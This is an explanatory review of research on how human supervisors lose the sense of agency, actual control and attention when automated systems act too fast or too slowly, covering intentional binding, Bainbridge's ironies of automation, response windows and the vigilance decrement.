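# Loss of human agency when automated systems act too slowly or too quickly for the people supervising them

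## What does it mean to lose a sense of agency to an automated system?

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling events through one's own actions, such as switching on a light or steering a car. Autopilots, network defences and AI agents change the conditions for it by taking over work that people used to do by hand and leaving them to watch and step in when something goes wrong. People in that position can lose the feeling of control, actual control, or both. Their attention can drift when a system does very little for a long time, and they cannot follow a system that does too much too quickly.

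Two invented scenes can help distinguish these. On a survey ship, an operator is in the seventh hour of watching an uncrewed underwater vehicle map the seabed. The vehicle steers itself, and he hasn't had to intervene since his watch began. He has a working button that brings it to the surface. For the last forty minutes, water has been seeping into one compartment. The vehicle's controller has been adjusting the fins to keep it level, so the depth reading looks the same as it did in the first hour.

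An analyst supervises software that looks for intruders on a company's network. A month ago, she wrote a rule that lets the software isolate any computer where it finds signs of an intruder. This morning, by the time she has read the first alert, a minute after it arrived, the software has isolated forty computers.

### Feeling, judgement and actual control

Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is immediate and present while a person acts, without any thought about who is acting. The judgement is the conclusion a person reaches when asked afterwards whether they caused or controlled an outcome. According to *The experience of agency*, the judgement draws on the feeling but also on context, background beliefs and social norms, so the two can differ. Someone alone in a room who moves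 a chair and hears an unexpected crash may not feel that they caused it, but still conclude that they did because nobody else could have.

Unlike the sense of agency, actual control is the ability to change what the system does in time to change the outcome, whether or not anyone feels it. Moore uses pedestrian crossing buttons as an example of feeling in control without having control. A survey in New York found that most of these buttons do nothing because timers run the lights, and the people who press them mostly don't notice.

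The survey operator is in the opposite position. He has actual control, because he could still save the vehicle, but for hours he has done nothing that would give him a feeling of control. If the captain asked, he would probably say that he was in charge. The analyst had no control over the forty isolations as they happened. She can reconnect the computers, but she can't undo the interruption to people's work. Her judgement of whether she was in charge could go either way, since she wrote the rule but did not choose any of the forty computers. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, make a similar distinction between the sense of having initiated an action and the sense of controlling its course.

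### Where the feeling comes from

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency, the comparator model, comes from research on how the brain controls movement. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a light switch. A person wants the light on, and the motor system turns that goal into a command that moves the hand. Meanwhile, a copy of the command goes to a predictive system called a forward model, which predicts what the person will perceive, in this case a lit room. The brain then compares the prediction with the sensory input. A match produces the feeling of control, which weakens as the mismatch grows, for instance if the bulb stays dark or glows the wrong colour.

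According to the model, the comparison cannot take place in either scene. The operator issues no commands, so there are no predictions to check. The analyst sees many results, but none follows from a movement she has just made.

Schreiner and colleagues think the comparator model is wrong about what the brain compares. Their participants moved a pen towards a target on a screen, with the arm under a cloak and the cursor invisible, so that only the target's colour told them whether they had hit it. On some trials the experimenters falsified the colour, so a hit could turn the target red and a near miss could turn it green. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible they felt for the colour. The comparator model implies high ratings whenever the colour matches the shot, including when the target turns red after a miss. Instead, the ratings depended on whether the goal appeared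 to have been met. Participants felt responsible for green but not for red, regardless of whether they had actually hit the target.

That result is strong but limited in scope. Each of the two experiments had sixteen participants, and the ratings are closer to judgements of control than to the unreflective feeling of it. The falsified trials in the first experiment also lay close to the target's edge, where a prediction from the motor command might not distinguish a hit from a miss. The second experiment widened the band of near misses to address this and led to the same conclusion. If that conclusion is right, someone supervising a machine that keeps delivering what they want could go on feeling in control even with no ability to change anything.

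The psychologist Daniel Wegner's rival theory leaves out the motor system almost entirely. He proposed that people feel they caused an event when they thought of it beforehand, the thought fits the event, and no other cause is apparent. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues describe an experiment along these lines in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (2012). Participants saw the word "deer", then typed at random for five minutes without seeing the screen. Afterwards they claimed more authorship of "deer" than of other words, though they had typed none of them. The analyst's situation doesn't meet Wegner's first condition, because her thoughts come after the isolations, or his third, because the software is an obvious other cause. Moore favours a compromise in which the brain weighs motor and external cues by how reliable each is.

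### Measuring the feeling through the perception of time

Researchers measure the judgement of agency with a rating scale and the feeling of agency mostly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

One of the two main ways to measure it is the clock method, which the review *Decoding time from space* describes. The participant watches a rotating pointer, presses a key, hears a tone about a quarter of a second later, and reports where the pointer stood at the press or at the tone. Trials with only the press or only the tone serve as a baseline. In the experiment that introduced the effect, by Patrick Haggard and colleagues, the tone came 250 milliseconds after the press. Berberian and colleagues report that participants placed the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 46 milliseconds too early, so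 the perceived gap shrank to 189 milliseconds. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the shifts reversed and the perceived gap grew to 308 milliseconds.

In the other method, interval estimation, participants estimate how long the gap between the action and its effect was. It is quicker and works better for complicated tasks, but it can't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect shifted.

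Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used interval estimation on something close to the analyst's situation. In their second experiment, 50 people recruited online played a game in which they pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. In one condition, participants set the direction with an arrow key. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. People underestimated the gap between their key press and the voice, but not the gap between the voice and the movement, and who chose the direction made no difference to either estimate. It did make a large difference to whether they said afterwards that they had caused the movement. They mostly judged that they had after rounds in which they picked the direction and won points,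 but mostly judged that they had not after rounds with the space bar.

The difference in the judgements is clear, but the evidence about the feeling is weaker. The second gap began with the computer's voice rather than with an action by the participant, so a lack of binding there may only mean that people were timing two outside events. The main tests also used residuals, which are what is left of the errors after a regression has removed the effect of interval length. Residuals average near zero across a data set, so zero is a poor marker of "no binding", although the paper reports a similar pattern in the raw errors.

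This is part of a larger dispute over whether binding has anything to do with agency. The evidence that it does includes the reversal after induced twitches and a body of studies, cited in *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies*, that found binding only after voluntary actions. However, *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports binding when the cause was mechanical rather than intentional. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* reports binding of the same size with and without an intentional act, in a virtual-reality set-up that matched what participants perceived. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events that participants could predict about equally well. The interval seemed no shorter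 to participants after voluntary movements than after passive ones, though both produced binding relative to the outside events. Kong and colleagues attribute the effect to prediction and to the way the brain combines the senses.

The reversal is also inconclusive. The review *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the reversal fits causal inference better than intention, and that any extra effect of intention found in studies is rather small.

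How participants report an interval can also change the results. In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) ran the same online task with two ways of answering, typing an estimate or reproducing the interval with two key presses, and got different and often opposite patterns. Their intervals ran up to 2.6 seconds, far longer than those of Didion and colleagues, but the same caution about online estimates applies to both studies.

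On balance, the critics have the stronger argument. Binding probably tracks how predictable an effect is and whether it seems to follow from its cause, which often accompany agency but are not the same as it. A binding result is therefore weak evidence about agency on its own, and stronger evidence when people's own reports of control change with it.

### From doing to supervising

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while a machine carries out the actions. This can lead to the "out of the loop" problem, in which supervisors are slow to detect a failure, unsure what state the system is in, and badly placed to take over. Engineers had often expected supervision to be the same job with less work. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) attributes the problem to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the machine, and the lower engagement of people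 who have less to do. Berberian and colleagues suspect that a lost sense of agency is part of the cause, and they quote a common worry among pilots about whether the human or the machine is in control now. Their suggestion is a hypothesis, since a pilot could also lose track of the aircraft first and then lose the feeling of control.

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical and other process plants. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over in emergencies, and automation damages the ability to do either. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator may be closer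 to a novice when taking over, and by then something is already wrong with the plant. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Those running a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who has to act at once has no time to do this. Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

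The irony most relevant to fast systems is that a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. Nobody can do that in real time, so the supervisor can only judge in general terms whether the decisions look acceptable.

Bainbridge also considered how the work affects operators. Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who helped define supervisory control, had already written about the alienation and powerlessness of operators under computer control. Bainbridge called monitoring "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators switched the process to manual. She also cited a preliminary survey by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators of more controllable processes tended to feel a stronger sense of achievement,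 and operators of fast-changing processes tended to have more stress and worse health. These are correlations, and Bainbridge warned that she was greatly simplifying them.

### Tempo

Tempo is how fast a system produces important events compared with how fast its supervisor can notice, understand and respond to them. It depends on how often important events occur, how long the supervisor has to keep watch, and the response window, which is the time between the first sign that someone needs to intervene and the moment when intervening no longer helps. Intervening means stopping, correcting, overriding or taking over from the system.

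For a single event, the condition for actual control is

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < W$$

where $W$ is the response window. When events come in a stream, the supervisor also has to keep up. If they arrive at a rate $r$ and each takes a time $h$ to deal with, a backlog grows whenever $r \times h$ is greater than 1.

The analyst's morning does not meet the second condition. The system isolates forty computers in one minute, and she needs a minute to check each one. If a wrongly isolated computer can stay off the network for ten minutes without harm, she can check only about the first ten in time, however alert she is. This is high-tempo automation, which acts, or piles up actions, faster than its supervisor can follow.

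The survey operator faces slow-tempo automation, in which important events are too rare or gradual to hold a supervisor's attention. He has one event to deal with in seven hours, and pressing the button takes a second. He may not notice the event, however, and he becomes less likely to notice it as the watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

An operator may have little time to respond even when events unfold slowly. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a failure by compensating for it, so the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control. The underwater vehicle's fins hide flooding in this way. If the operator can see no sign of trouble until the fins reach their limit and the vehicle tips, he has only a few minutes left out of an hour of flooding, and he will need some of them to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought manual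 shutdown could work where a process can be left for several minutes while the operator finds out what is happening. For failures that unfold within seconds, she saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant. The National Academies cite cybersecurity as a case where an AI system may have to act by itself because there is too little time for a person to intervene, which is why the analyst wrote her rule.

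## How do the amount and the timing of automation change the feeling of control?

The designers of an automated system decide how much of a task it takes over, when it acts, and how quickly it responds to the person in charge, and experimenters have varied all three. When a machine makes people's decisions for them, their sense of agency usually weakens. When it helps them carry out their own decisions, they can feel more in control than they would unaided, even though they control less. A delay of less than half a second between an action and its result is also enough to weaken the sense of agency.

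### Taking over the steps of a decision

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used a flight simulator to test how people's sense of control changes as a machine takes over more steps of a task. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft, watched a plane follow a set path on a screen. When another aircraft appeared on the path, the system circled it in red. Avoiding that aircraft required choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it.

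The experiment had four levels of automation. At the first, participants did everything after the warning. At the second, the system chose the heading, and participants set and engaged it. At the third, the system also set the heading, and participants only pressed the button to engage it. At the fourth, they just watched. A message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the heading was engaged, reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the length of that gap. After nine trials at each level, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

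With each step the system took over, participants estimated a longer gap and gave lower ratings. Berberian and colleagues treat a longer estimate as a sign of weaker intentional binding, and therefore of a weaker feeling of agency. Participants pressed the same button and estimated the gap from that press at all levels except full automation, so whatever lengthened their estimates must have happened before the press. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the feeling of agency, and that comparing the result with a prediction can't fully explain it. According to a later review, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, the result also means that automation weakens people's perception that an action caused its effect.

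The ratings are less informative than the time estimates, because participants who had done less of the work may have reported, correctly, that they had done less. But at the shortest gap, 750 milliseconds, the time estimates did not differ significantly between levels of automation. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding needs a delay that suits the task, much as rats learn best to avoid a food when illness follows after a delay that is normal for their digestion. Participants gave only one rating per level, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings differed between levels at that gap.

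Berberian and colleagues also found an average correlation of −0.84 between each participant's time estimates and ratings, which they take as support for binding as a measure of agency. But each correlation uses only four points, one per level of automation, so any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly, whether or not they measure the same thing.

Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, found the same order in a much larger group with a much simpler task. They divided 180 online participants, all students, among three conditions. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, another pressed it when the computer prompted them, and in the third condition the computer acted alone. A tone followed 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds later, and participants reproduced the gap by pressing the space bar twice. On average,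 their reproductions were 29 milliseconds too short when they acted freely, 31 too long after a prompt, and 84 too long when the computer acted.

Those differences are small compared with the standard deviations of roughly 370 to 410 milliseconds, and they concern only binding, since Zanatto and colleagues did not ask participants how much control they felt. They are still consistent with the flight simulator study's finding that events before the key press matter, because people who pressed the key when the computer prompted them showed less binding than people who chose for themselves when to press it.

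Zanatto and colleagues also varied mental workload by having participants remember either two or eight letters during each trial. Remembering eight letters made the gap seem longer only in the prompted condition, where the average error rose from 2 to 61 milliseconds. Extra mental work therefore either lengthened estimates or left them unchanged, which counts against the explanation that participants who did more of the steps in the flight simulator gave shorter estimates because they were busier and lost track of time.

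### When help makes people feel more in control

In 2012, David Coyle and colleagues varied how much a computer helped people with a task. According to Didion and colleagues, Coyle's team found that a little help supported people's sense of agency, while a lot of help reduced it, even when that help let them reach their goals.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found that people could accept a great deal of help before they felt less in control. They ran two experiments with thirty people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving white bar, and the computer secretly reduced their errors according to the rule

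$$\text{error shown} = (1 - a) \times \text{error made}$$

where $a$ is the level of automation. At 0%, the cursor went exactly where the joystick sent it. At 33%, a cursor that should have been 30 millimetres off centre appeared about 20 millimetres off. At 100%, it stayed on the centre whatever the participant did. Each trial lasted less than seventeen seconds, and afterwards participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the cursor had been under their control and how well they had performed.

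In the first experiment, participants felt more in control at 33% automation than with none. At 66%, their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those with no automation, and at 100% they were lower. They rated their own performance highest at 100%. The second experiment tested levels of 80, 85, 90 and 95% to find where the sense of control began to decline, and Ueda and colleagues concluded that this happened above 90%.

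This conflicts less with the flight simulator study than it seems to, because the two teams automated different things. Berberian and colleagues' system took over whole steps, starting with the decision about where to go. In Ueda and colleagues' study, participants always made that decision themselves and had to keep moving the joystick, because the cursor disappeared if they stopped for more than a second. At 90% automation, the screen showed only a tenth of any error they made. They had little chance to notice this, because the computer was moving the cursor to the place they were trying to reach.

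At full automation, participants had more chance to notice a mismatch between their hand and the cursor. Ueda and colleagues show examples of one participant's movements. At 33 and 66% automation, the joystick followed the bar about as well as it did without automation. At 100%, when the participant saw no errors to correct, the joystick clearly failed to follow the bar, while the cursor tracked it perfectly. This visible mismatch could explain why people felt less in control when they rated their performance highest.

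Secrecy probably contributed too. Ueda and colleagues did not tell participants about the automation, whereas those in the flight simulator could see what the system was doing. On Wegner's theory, seeing this would weaken their feeling of control. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which computer assistance increased the sense of agency even though participants knew about it.

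The tasks also differed in whether automation could improve anything people cared about. Zanatto and colleagues' participants produced a tone, which they could not do well or badly. In the tracking task, automation visibly improved participants' performance. Schreiner and colleagues found that people feel responsible when a goal appears to have been met, so we would expect higher ratings in that task. Success alone is not enough, though, given the drop at full automation and Coyle and colleagues' result. Most likely, people feel in control when they have chosen the goal, the outcome fits it, and what they see appears to follow from what they are doing.

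Visual feedback can make people feel more in control than they are. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), participants pressed a key to brake a moving circle near a goal. The researchers told them that in some trials the circle would stop automatically, regardless of the key. These automatic trials made up 86% of the total, and in half of them the circle briefly flashed white at the key press. Participants felt more in control of stopping the circle when it flashed, although the flash had nothing to do with stopping it. A designer could therefore raise operators' ratings of control without giving them any actual control.

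### Giving instructions to a machine

Ueda and colleagues' participants kept their hands on the joystick, but someone who instructs a machine to do the work has less to do and may have specified very little of the result. Research on people who give orders to other people suggests that this reduces the sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe one experiment in which participants felt less agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves, and another in which participants' sense of agency grew with the number of actions they could choose from.

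Didion and colleagues adapted an earlier experiment in which a human leader pressed a button to signal a human follower to press a second button, which produced a final effect. In that earlier experiment, the leader showed temporal binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the final effect.

In their first experiment, Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. They recruited 36 people online and analysed data from 35. Participants pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. As in their second experiment, either the participant or the computer chose the direction. Participants underestimated the gap between their key press and the beep, and overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. Their errors for the gap between the beep and the voice did not differ significantly from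 zero. Who chose the direction made no difference to these estimates.

Part of the overestimate may come from the method of analysis. Didion and colleagues analysed residuals here too, so an underestimate of one gap pushes the others upwards. Binding seems to have weakened along the chain from key press to outcome, but the experiment can't show exactly where it disappeared.

Didion and colleagues added points and a game character in their second experiment because they worried that the movement of a square meant nothing to participants. Participants did care about the points, since they chose the winning direction in 99% of the rounds where they had a choice. Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge themselves to have caused an outcome when their command was specific and the outcome was meaningful. The evidence supports the claim about specific commands, since participants did not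 claim the movement as their own even when they won points with the space bar.

Didion and colleagues asked for judgements only in the game and had no comparison without points, so their study gives no evidence for the role of meaning. A specific command also gave participants real control over the direction, so their judgements may simply have been accurate. However, Didion and colleagues asked how far participants felt they had caused the character to move, and pressing the space bar did that too. Participants seem to have answered as though the question were about where the character went.

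The analyst who wrote the isolation rule is in a similar position to someone pressing the space bar. If people judge their agency by what they specified, she may not see the forty isolations as her doing.

People's beliefs about a machine can also affect their judgement when they act themselves. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) reports two online experiments on people who believed that software might act in their place. A circle grew on the screen, and participants had to stop it with a key press before it turned red. They lost points in every round. They lost fewer the later they stopped the circle, but they lost the most if it turned red.

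Participants worked alone in some blocks and with "Bobby" in others. Bobby was a smiling icon that the researchers introduced as a virtual partner who could also stop the circle. It was a program ready to act on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

Le and colleagues analysed the rounds that participants had stopped themselves. In the first experiment (123 people analysed), participants rated their control at 69 out of 100 when working alone and 63 with Bobby. In the second (102 people), the ratings were 72 and 62. When Bobby watched but could not act, the rating was 70, not significantly different from working alone. So participants felt less in control of their own successful actions because Bobby could have acted instead; Bobby's presence alone did not have that effect.

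One weakness is that Bobby acted only late in a round, so the rounds left for participants to stop may have included more early stops. Participants lost more points when they stopped early, and losing points could itself have lowered their ratings. People also don't use the rating scale literally. In the first experiment, participants who only watched the circle stop by itself still rated their control at 32 on average.

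Participants' perception of time changed in the opposite direction. In the first experiment, they reproduced the gap between the tone at their key press and the circle's change of colour at 98% of its true length when alone and 91% with Bobby. In the second, the figures were 89% and 84%. Le and colleagues suggest that binding was stronger with Bobby because participants then had a real choice, since they could leave the circle to him. The statistical support is thin. The Bayes factor for the two experiments together is only 3, so the data are about three times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. Even so, binding clearly did not fall along with the ratings as it had in the flight simulator, which is another reason not to treat it as a substitute for asking people how much control they feel.

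People's feeling of control may depend on whether they think the machine acts on purpose. Le and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Ciardo and colleagues, in which participants had to stop a balloon inflating before it burst. Participants felt less in control when a robot could also stop the balloon, but not when they worked with a mechanical pump. But when Le and colleagues measured how readily each participant attributed human qualities to machines and animals, they found no relation to how much control the participant felt with Bobby.

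### Delay, anticipation and rhythm

People can feel less in control of a machine that responds late, even when it does exactly what they command. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had seventeen students steer a moving dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each key press, and the students rated their control from 1 to 9 after each trial. Their ratings fell with each increase in the delay.

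Wen and colleagues also varied the amount of help in the same experiment. In half of the trials, once the dot was heading roughly the right way, the computer ignored commands that would have turned it away from the square. The researchers did not mention this help, but they warned the students that the dot might sometimes respond late or be out of their control. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the help made no difference to the ratings or to how quickly the students reached the square. At 400 and 700 milliseconds, when the students made more mistakes, they finished faster and felt more in control with the help than without it.

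The subtitle of Wen and colleagues' paper claims that performance matters more than the association between action and feedback. That fits the effect of the help, but the delay affected the ratings much more than the help did. A longer delay also made the students slower, so the experiment can't separate the effect of late feedback from that of poor performance.

Isono and Yanagisawa (2023), in *Predictive Wand*, explain the effect of delay through prediction, as the comparator model does. Someone steering a machine that responds late has to aim from where it will be when the command takes effect, and works that out from the commands they have just given. In Isono and Yanagisawa's model, the uncertainty of that prediction is

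$$\tilde{\sigma}^2_{t+d} = \sigma^2_t + b^2\,\frac{d(d+1)}{2}\,\sigma^2_u + d\,\sigma^2_x$$

where $d$ is the delay in time steps, $\sigma^2_t$ is the uncertainty about where the machine is now, $b$ is how strongly a command moves it, $\sigma^2_u$ is the error in recalling recent commands, and $\sigma^2_x$ is the random disturbance at each step. The middle term grows roughly with the square of the delay, so twice the delay means about four times as much uncertainty from memory. The model treats the sense of agency as the opposite of surprise, so it falls as the machine's behaviour becomes harder to predict.

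Isono and Yanagisawa had 24 students steer a square along a winding course for 45 seconds at a time, with average delays of 200, 400 or 800 milliseconds. As the delay grew, the students felt less in control and spent less time on the course. In some runs, an arrow showed where the square would be once the delay had passed. The arrow helped preserve the feeling of control at 400 milliseconds, but it improved performance only at 800. This is some evidence that people need to be able to predict the machine, and that the feeling of control does not depend on performance alone.

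Isono and Yanagisawa, citing earlier work by Wen and colleagues, note that the effect of a given delay depends on the task. Delay also affects binding and ratings of control differently. In Zanatto and colleagues' study, when prompted participants had only two letters to remember, they showed binding only at delays longer than 1,750 milliseconds. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that a tone soon after the key press is also close to the computer's prompt, so people attribute the tone to the prompt. However, the key press always came between the prompt and the tone, so the tone was closer to the key press than to the prompt at every delay.

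They also recommend that systems give instructions about two seconds before a person has to act. Their experiment does not support that figure, because it varied the time between the key press and the tone, not the time between the prompt and the key press.

Machines can also act slightly before the person does. In *Preemptive Action* (2019), Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes sped up people's reactions by electrically stimulating their muscles. According to the paper's full title, this can work "without compromising agency". If so, people may not need to start a movement themselves to feel that it is theirs. A machine that moves someone's hand just before they would have moved it gives them the result they wanted at about the time they expected it. A prompt, by contrast, can arrive before the person has decided anything.

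When people and software take turns, the rhythm of the software's actions may also affect how much control people feel. Yu and Blackwell tested this with 22 people in *Effects of Timing on Users’ Agency during Mixed-Initiative Interaction* in 2017. In their first experiment, shapes appeared one after another at four places on a screen, and participants then recalled which shape had been where. Participants felt most in control of the pace when they clicked to bring up each shape. They felt less in control when the computer copied the timing of clicks they had just made, less still when it set a steady pace, and least when its timing was irregular.

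The difference between steady and irregular timing was only just significant. Yu and Blackwell set the steady pace to each participant's own average clicking speed, so people may have preferred it because it was familiar rather than because it was regular. In a second experiment, which used beeps instead of shapes, participants again rated themselves as more in control of the pace when they did some of the clicking, but Yu and Blackwell report no difference in those ratings between steady and irregular beeps from the computer.

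The researchers did find a difference when participants used a clock to report the time of the last beep, which they interpret as a loss of agency with irregular beeps. But participants took no action in either case, and a steady beep is easier to anticipate. The evidence about effort is more convincing. In both experiments, participants said that irregular timing took more effort than steady timing.

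Isono and Yanagisawa found no effect when they made delays less regular, but the standard deviation of their delays was only about 3 or 32 milliseconds. Yu and Blackwell's intervals ranged from 300 to 2,000 milliseconds. People may not notice small irregularities, while large ones may disrupt their expectations.

### From seconds to hours

The delays in these experiments lasted from 0.1 to 2.25 seconds. Participants steered continuously for at most 45 seconds, and whole sessions took about twenty minutes in Ueda and colleagues' study and half an hour in Wen and colleagues'. The survey operator's seven-hour watch is more than ten thousand times as long as the longest delay. Yu and Blackwell say there is no evidence yet that their findings apply on longer time scales, and the follow-up studies they describe would extend the intervals only to five seconds.

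The decline in the feeling of control as these delays lengthen can't be extrapolated to a watch lasting hours. A delay is the time between a person's action and its result, and the survey operator has taken no action, so the length of his watch is not a delay. Isono and Yanagisawa's explanation also depends on remembering a rapid series of recent commands, and they built their model for delays of less than a second.

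Judgements of agency can survive far longer gaps. Someone who plants tulip bulbs in October can take credit for the flowers in April because they remember planting the bulbs and know how they grow. A supervisor looking back over a shift can make the same kind of inference from memory, records and their beliefs about the machine. The experiments on delayed feedback give no reason to think that this judgement fades at any particular rate.

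The findings about the amount of automation are easier to apply to long watches, because they concern who does what. Participants in the flight simulator reported little involvement after nine trials of watching, so people can feel that the machine is in charge without hours of inactivity. A supervisor who makes no decisions is likely to start the watch with a weak sense of agency. None of these experiments varied how long people had been supervising, so they can't show whether this sense weakens further by the seventh hour or whether people get used to the role. They also tested students, online volunteers and laboratory staff, whereas an operator with years of experience may feel responsible for a machine that a newcomer would regard as acting alone.

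The analyst's case seems closer to the experiments because her software acts within seconds, but no participant had to deal with a growing backlog of completed actions. Most experiments paired one action with one result or gave people a single object to steer. The nearest equivalent was a memory task used by Zanatto and colleagues, in which people held eight letters in mind while they waited for a tone. The task made no difference to binding when the computer acted, perhaps because there was so little binding left to reduce.

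## Why does attention fail when an automated system is slow?

The experiments on agency were short, but psychologists have studied long watches since the Second World War. They have mostly measured whether people notice rare events, not how much in control people feel. People notice fewer of these events as a watch goes on, and much of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, comes in the first half-hour. Researchers still disagree about its cause, and about whether people become worse at recognising the events or just less willing to report them.

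### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why Royal Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their aircraft's radar. He studied the operators' working conditions and then recreated them in a laboratory (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

His participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank white face in small jumps, one each second. About twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump, which they had to report. The pointer moved about 1,800 times in that half hour, so about one movement in 150 was a signal. *The effect of transcranial alternating current stimulation on cognitive flexibility and attention* describes a version of the test in which a full circle takes a hundred steps and a key press counts as a detection only if it comes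 within eight seconds.

After half an hour, Mackworth's participants were doing roughly 10 to 15% worse, and they kept declining, though more slowly, for the rest of the watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to pay special attention made no difference, so simple unwillingness can't easily explain the decline. Exhaustion alone can't easily explain it either, because a telephone call provides little rest.

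People also become slower to respond. In another experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched for double jumps and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As the watch went on, they missed more double jumps and took longer to respond to the flashes. Both changes were much smaller in a group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes. Slower responses matter even when a supervisor notices everything, because they use up part of the response window.

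The typical curve of performance over time, steep at first and then flatter, describes groups better than individuals. Hemmerich and colleagues note that one person's performance rarely follows it. A manager therefore can't use the curve to work out how long a particular operator can safely keep watch.

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that experimenters create the decline in attention by making people keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that it also appears outside such experiments, in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. But they also cite a study in which people reading breast X-rays did not get worse at recognising signs of cancer over time. Those readers knew that a mistake could lead to a death. They also always had an image to judge, whereas someone supervising a machine can go for hours without having to make a decision.

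Mackworth's signals also disappeared immediately. In 1971, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the research and concluded that people's detection rate does not fall over time when signals remain in view. A warning that stays on the survey operator's screen is therefore safer than one that flashes once, if he looks at it while there is still time to respond.

### Too much work or too little

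One explanation is that keeping watch is hard work and uses up attention faster than people can recover it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which detection declined more when the task was more demanding or people lacked sleep. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, add that people report a high workload while keeping watch, and that measurements of blood flow in the brain support this.

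The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody has established what people run out of. One candidate is glucose, the sugar that neurons use as fuel, but researchers have found no effect of low blood sugar on sustained attention. Supporters can answer that the brain draws on a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, when a task seems worth the effort. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

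Other researchers think attention fails because people get too little stimulation. Monotony bores them, and they gradually stop engaging with the task and carry it out mindlessly. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which people performed worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and others in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. If watching had already used up people's attention, extra work should have worsened their performance.

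A related idea is that people's attention turns to their own thoughts. People report more thoughts unrelated to the task as time goes on, but these reports can't show whether they miss signals because their minds are wandering or their minds wander because they have already given up on the task. According to the resource-control account, people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the start but lose the control that keeps it on the task. The evidence is mixed. In one study, people whose control declined more also tended to show a larger decline in vigilance, but the correlation was small. In another, control did not decline at all.

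In experiments published in 2018, Jonas Gouraud and colleagues studied mind wandering with a task in which a simulated vehicle had to avoid obstacles. Participants' minds wandered more when they supervised an automated system than when they avoided the obstacles themselves. The system's reliability did not affect how often their minds wandered. This suggests that people's minds wander because they have little to do, and not only because they trust the machine.

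Another explanation is the opportunity-cost model, which holds that people constantly weigh the benefit of continuing a task against that of doing something else, usually without being aware of it. Someone who has watched an unchanging depth reading for an hour has gained little from it, so almost anything else looks more rewarding. The same is true of someone waiting for an AI agent to finish a long job. If the model is right, the supervisor is still able to pay attention, and rewards should restore performance. Hemmerich and colleagues report that they do, but only for a short time.

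Conscious boredom or daydreaming is unlikely to explain all of the decline in attention. Klein and Feltmate describe a similar decline in jumping spiders, which was smaller when researchers gave the spiders caffeine. The causes may differ between spiders and people, but the finding suggests that some of the decline comes from basic processes such as arousal or habituation.

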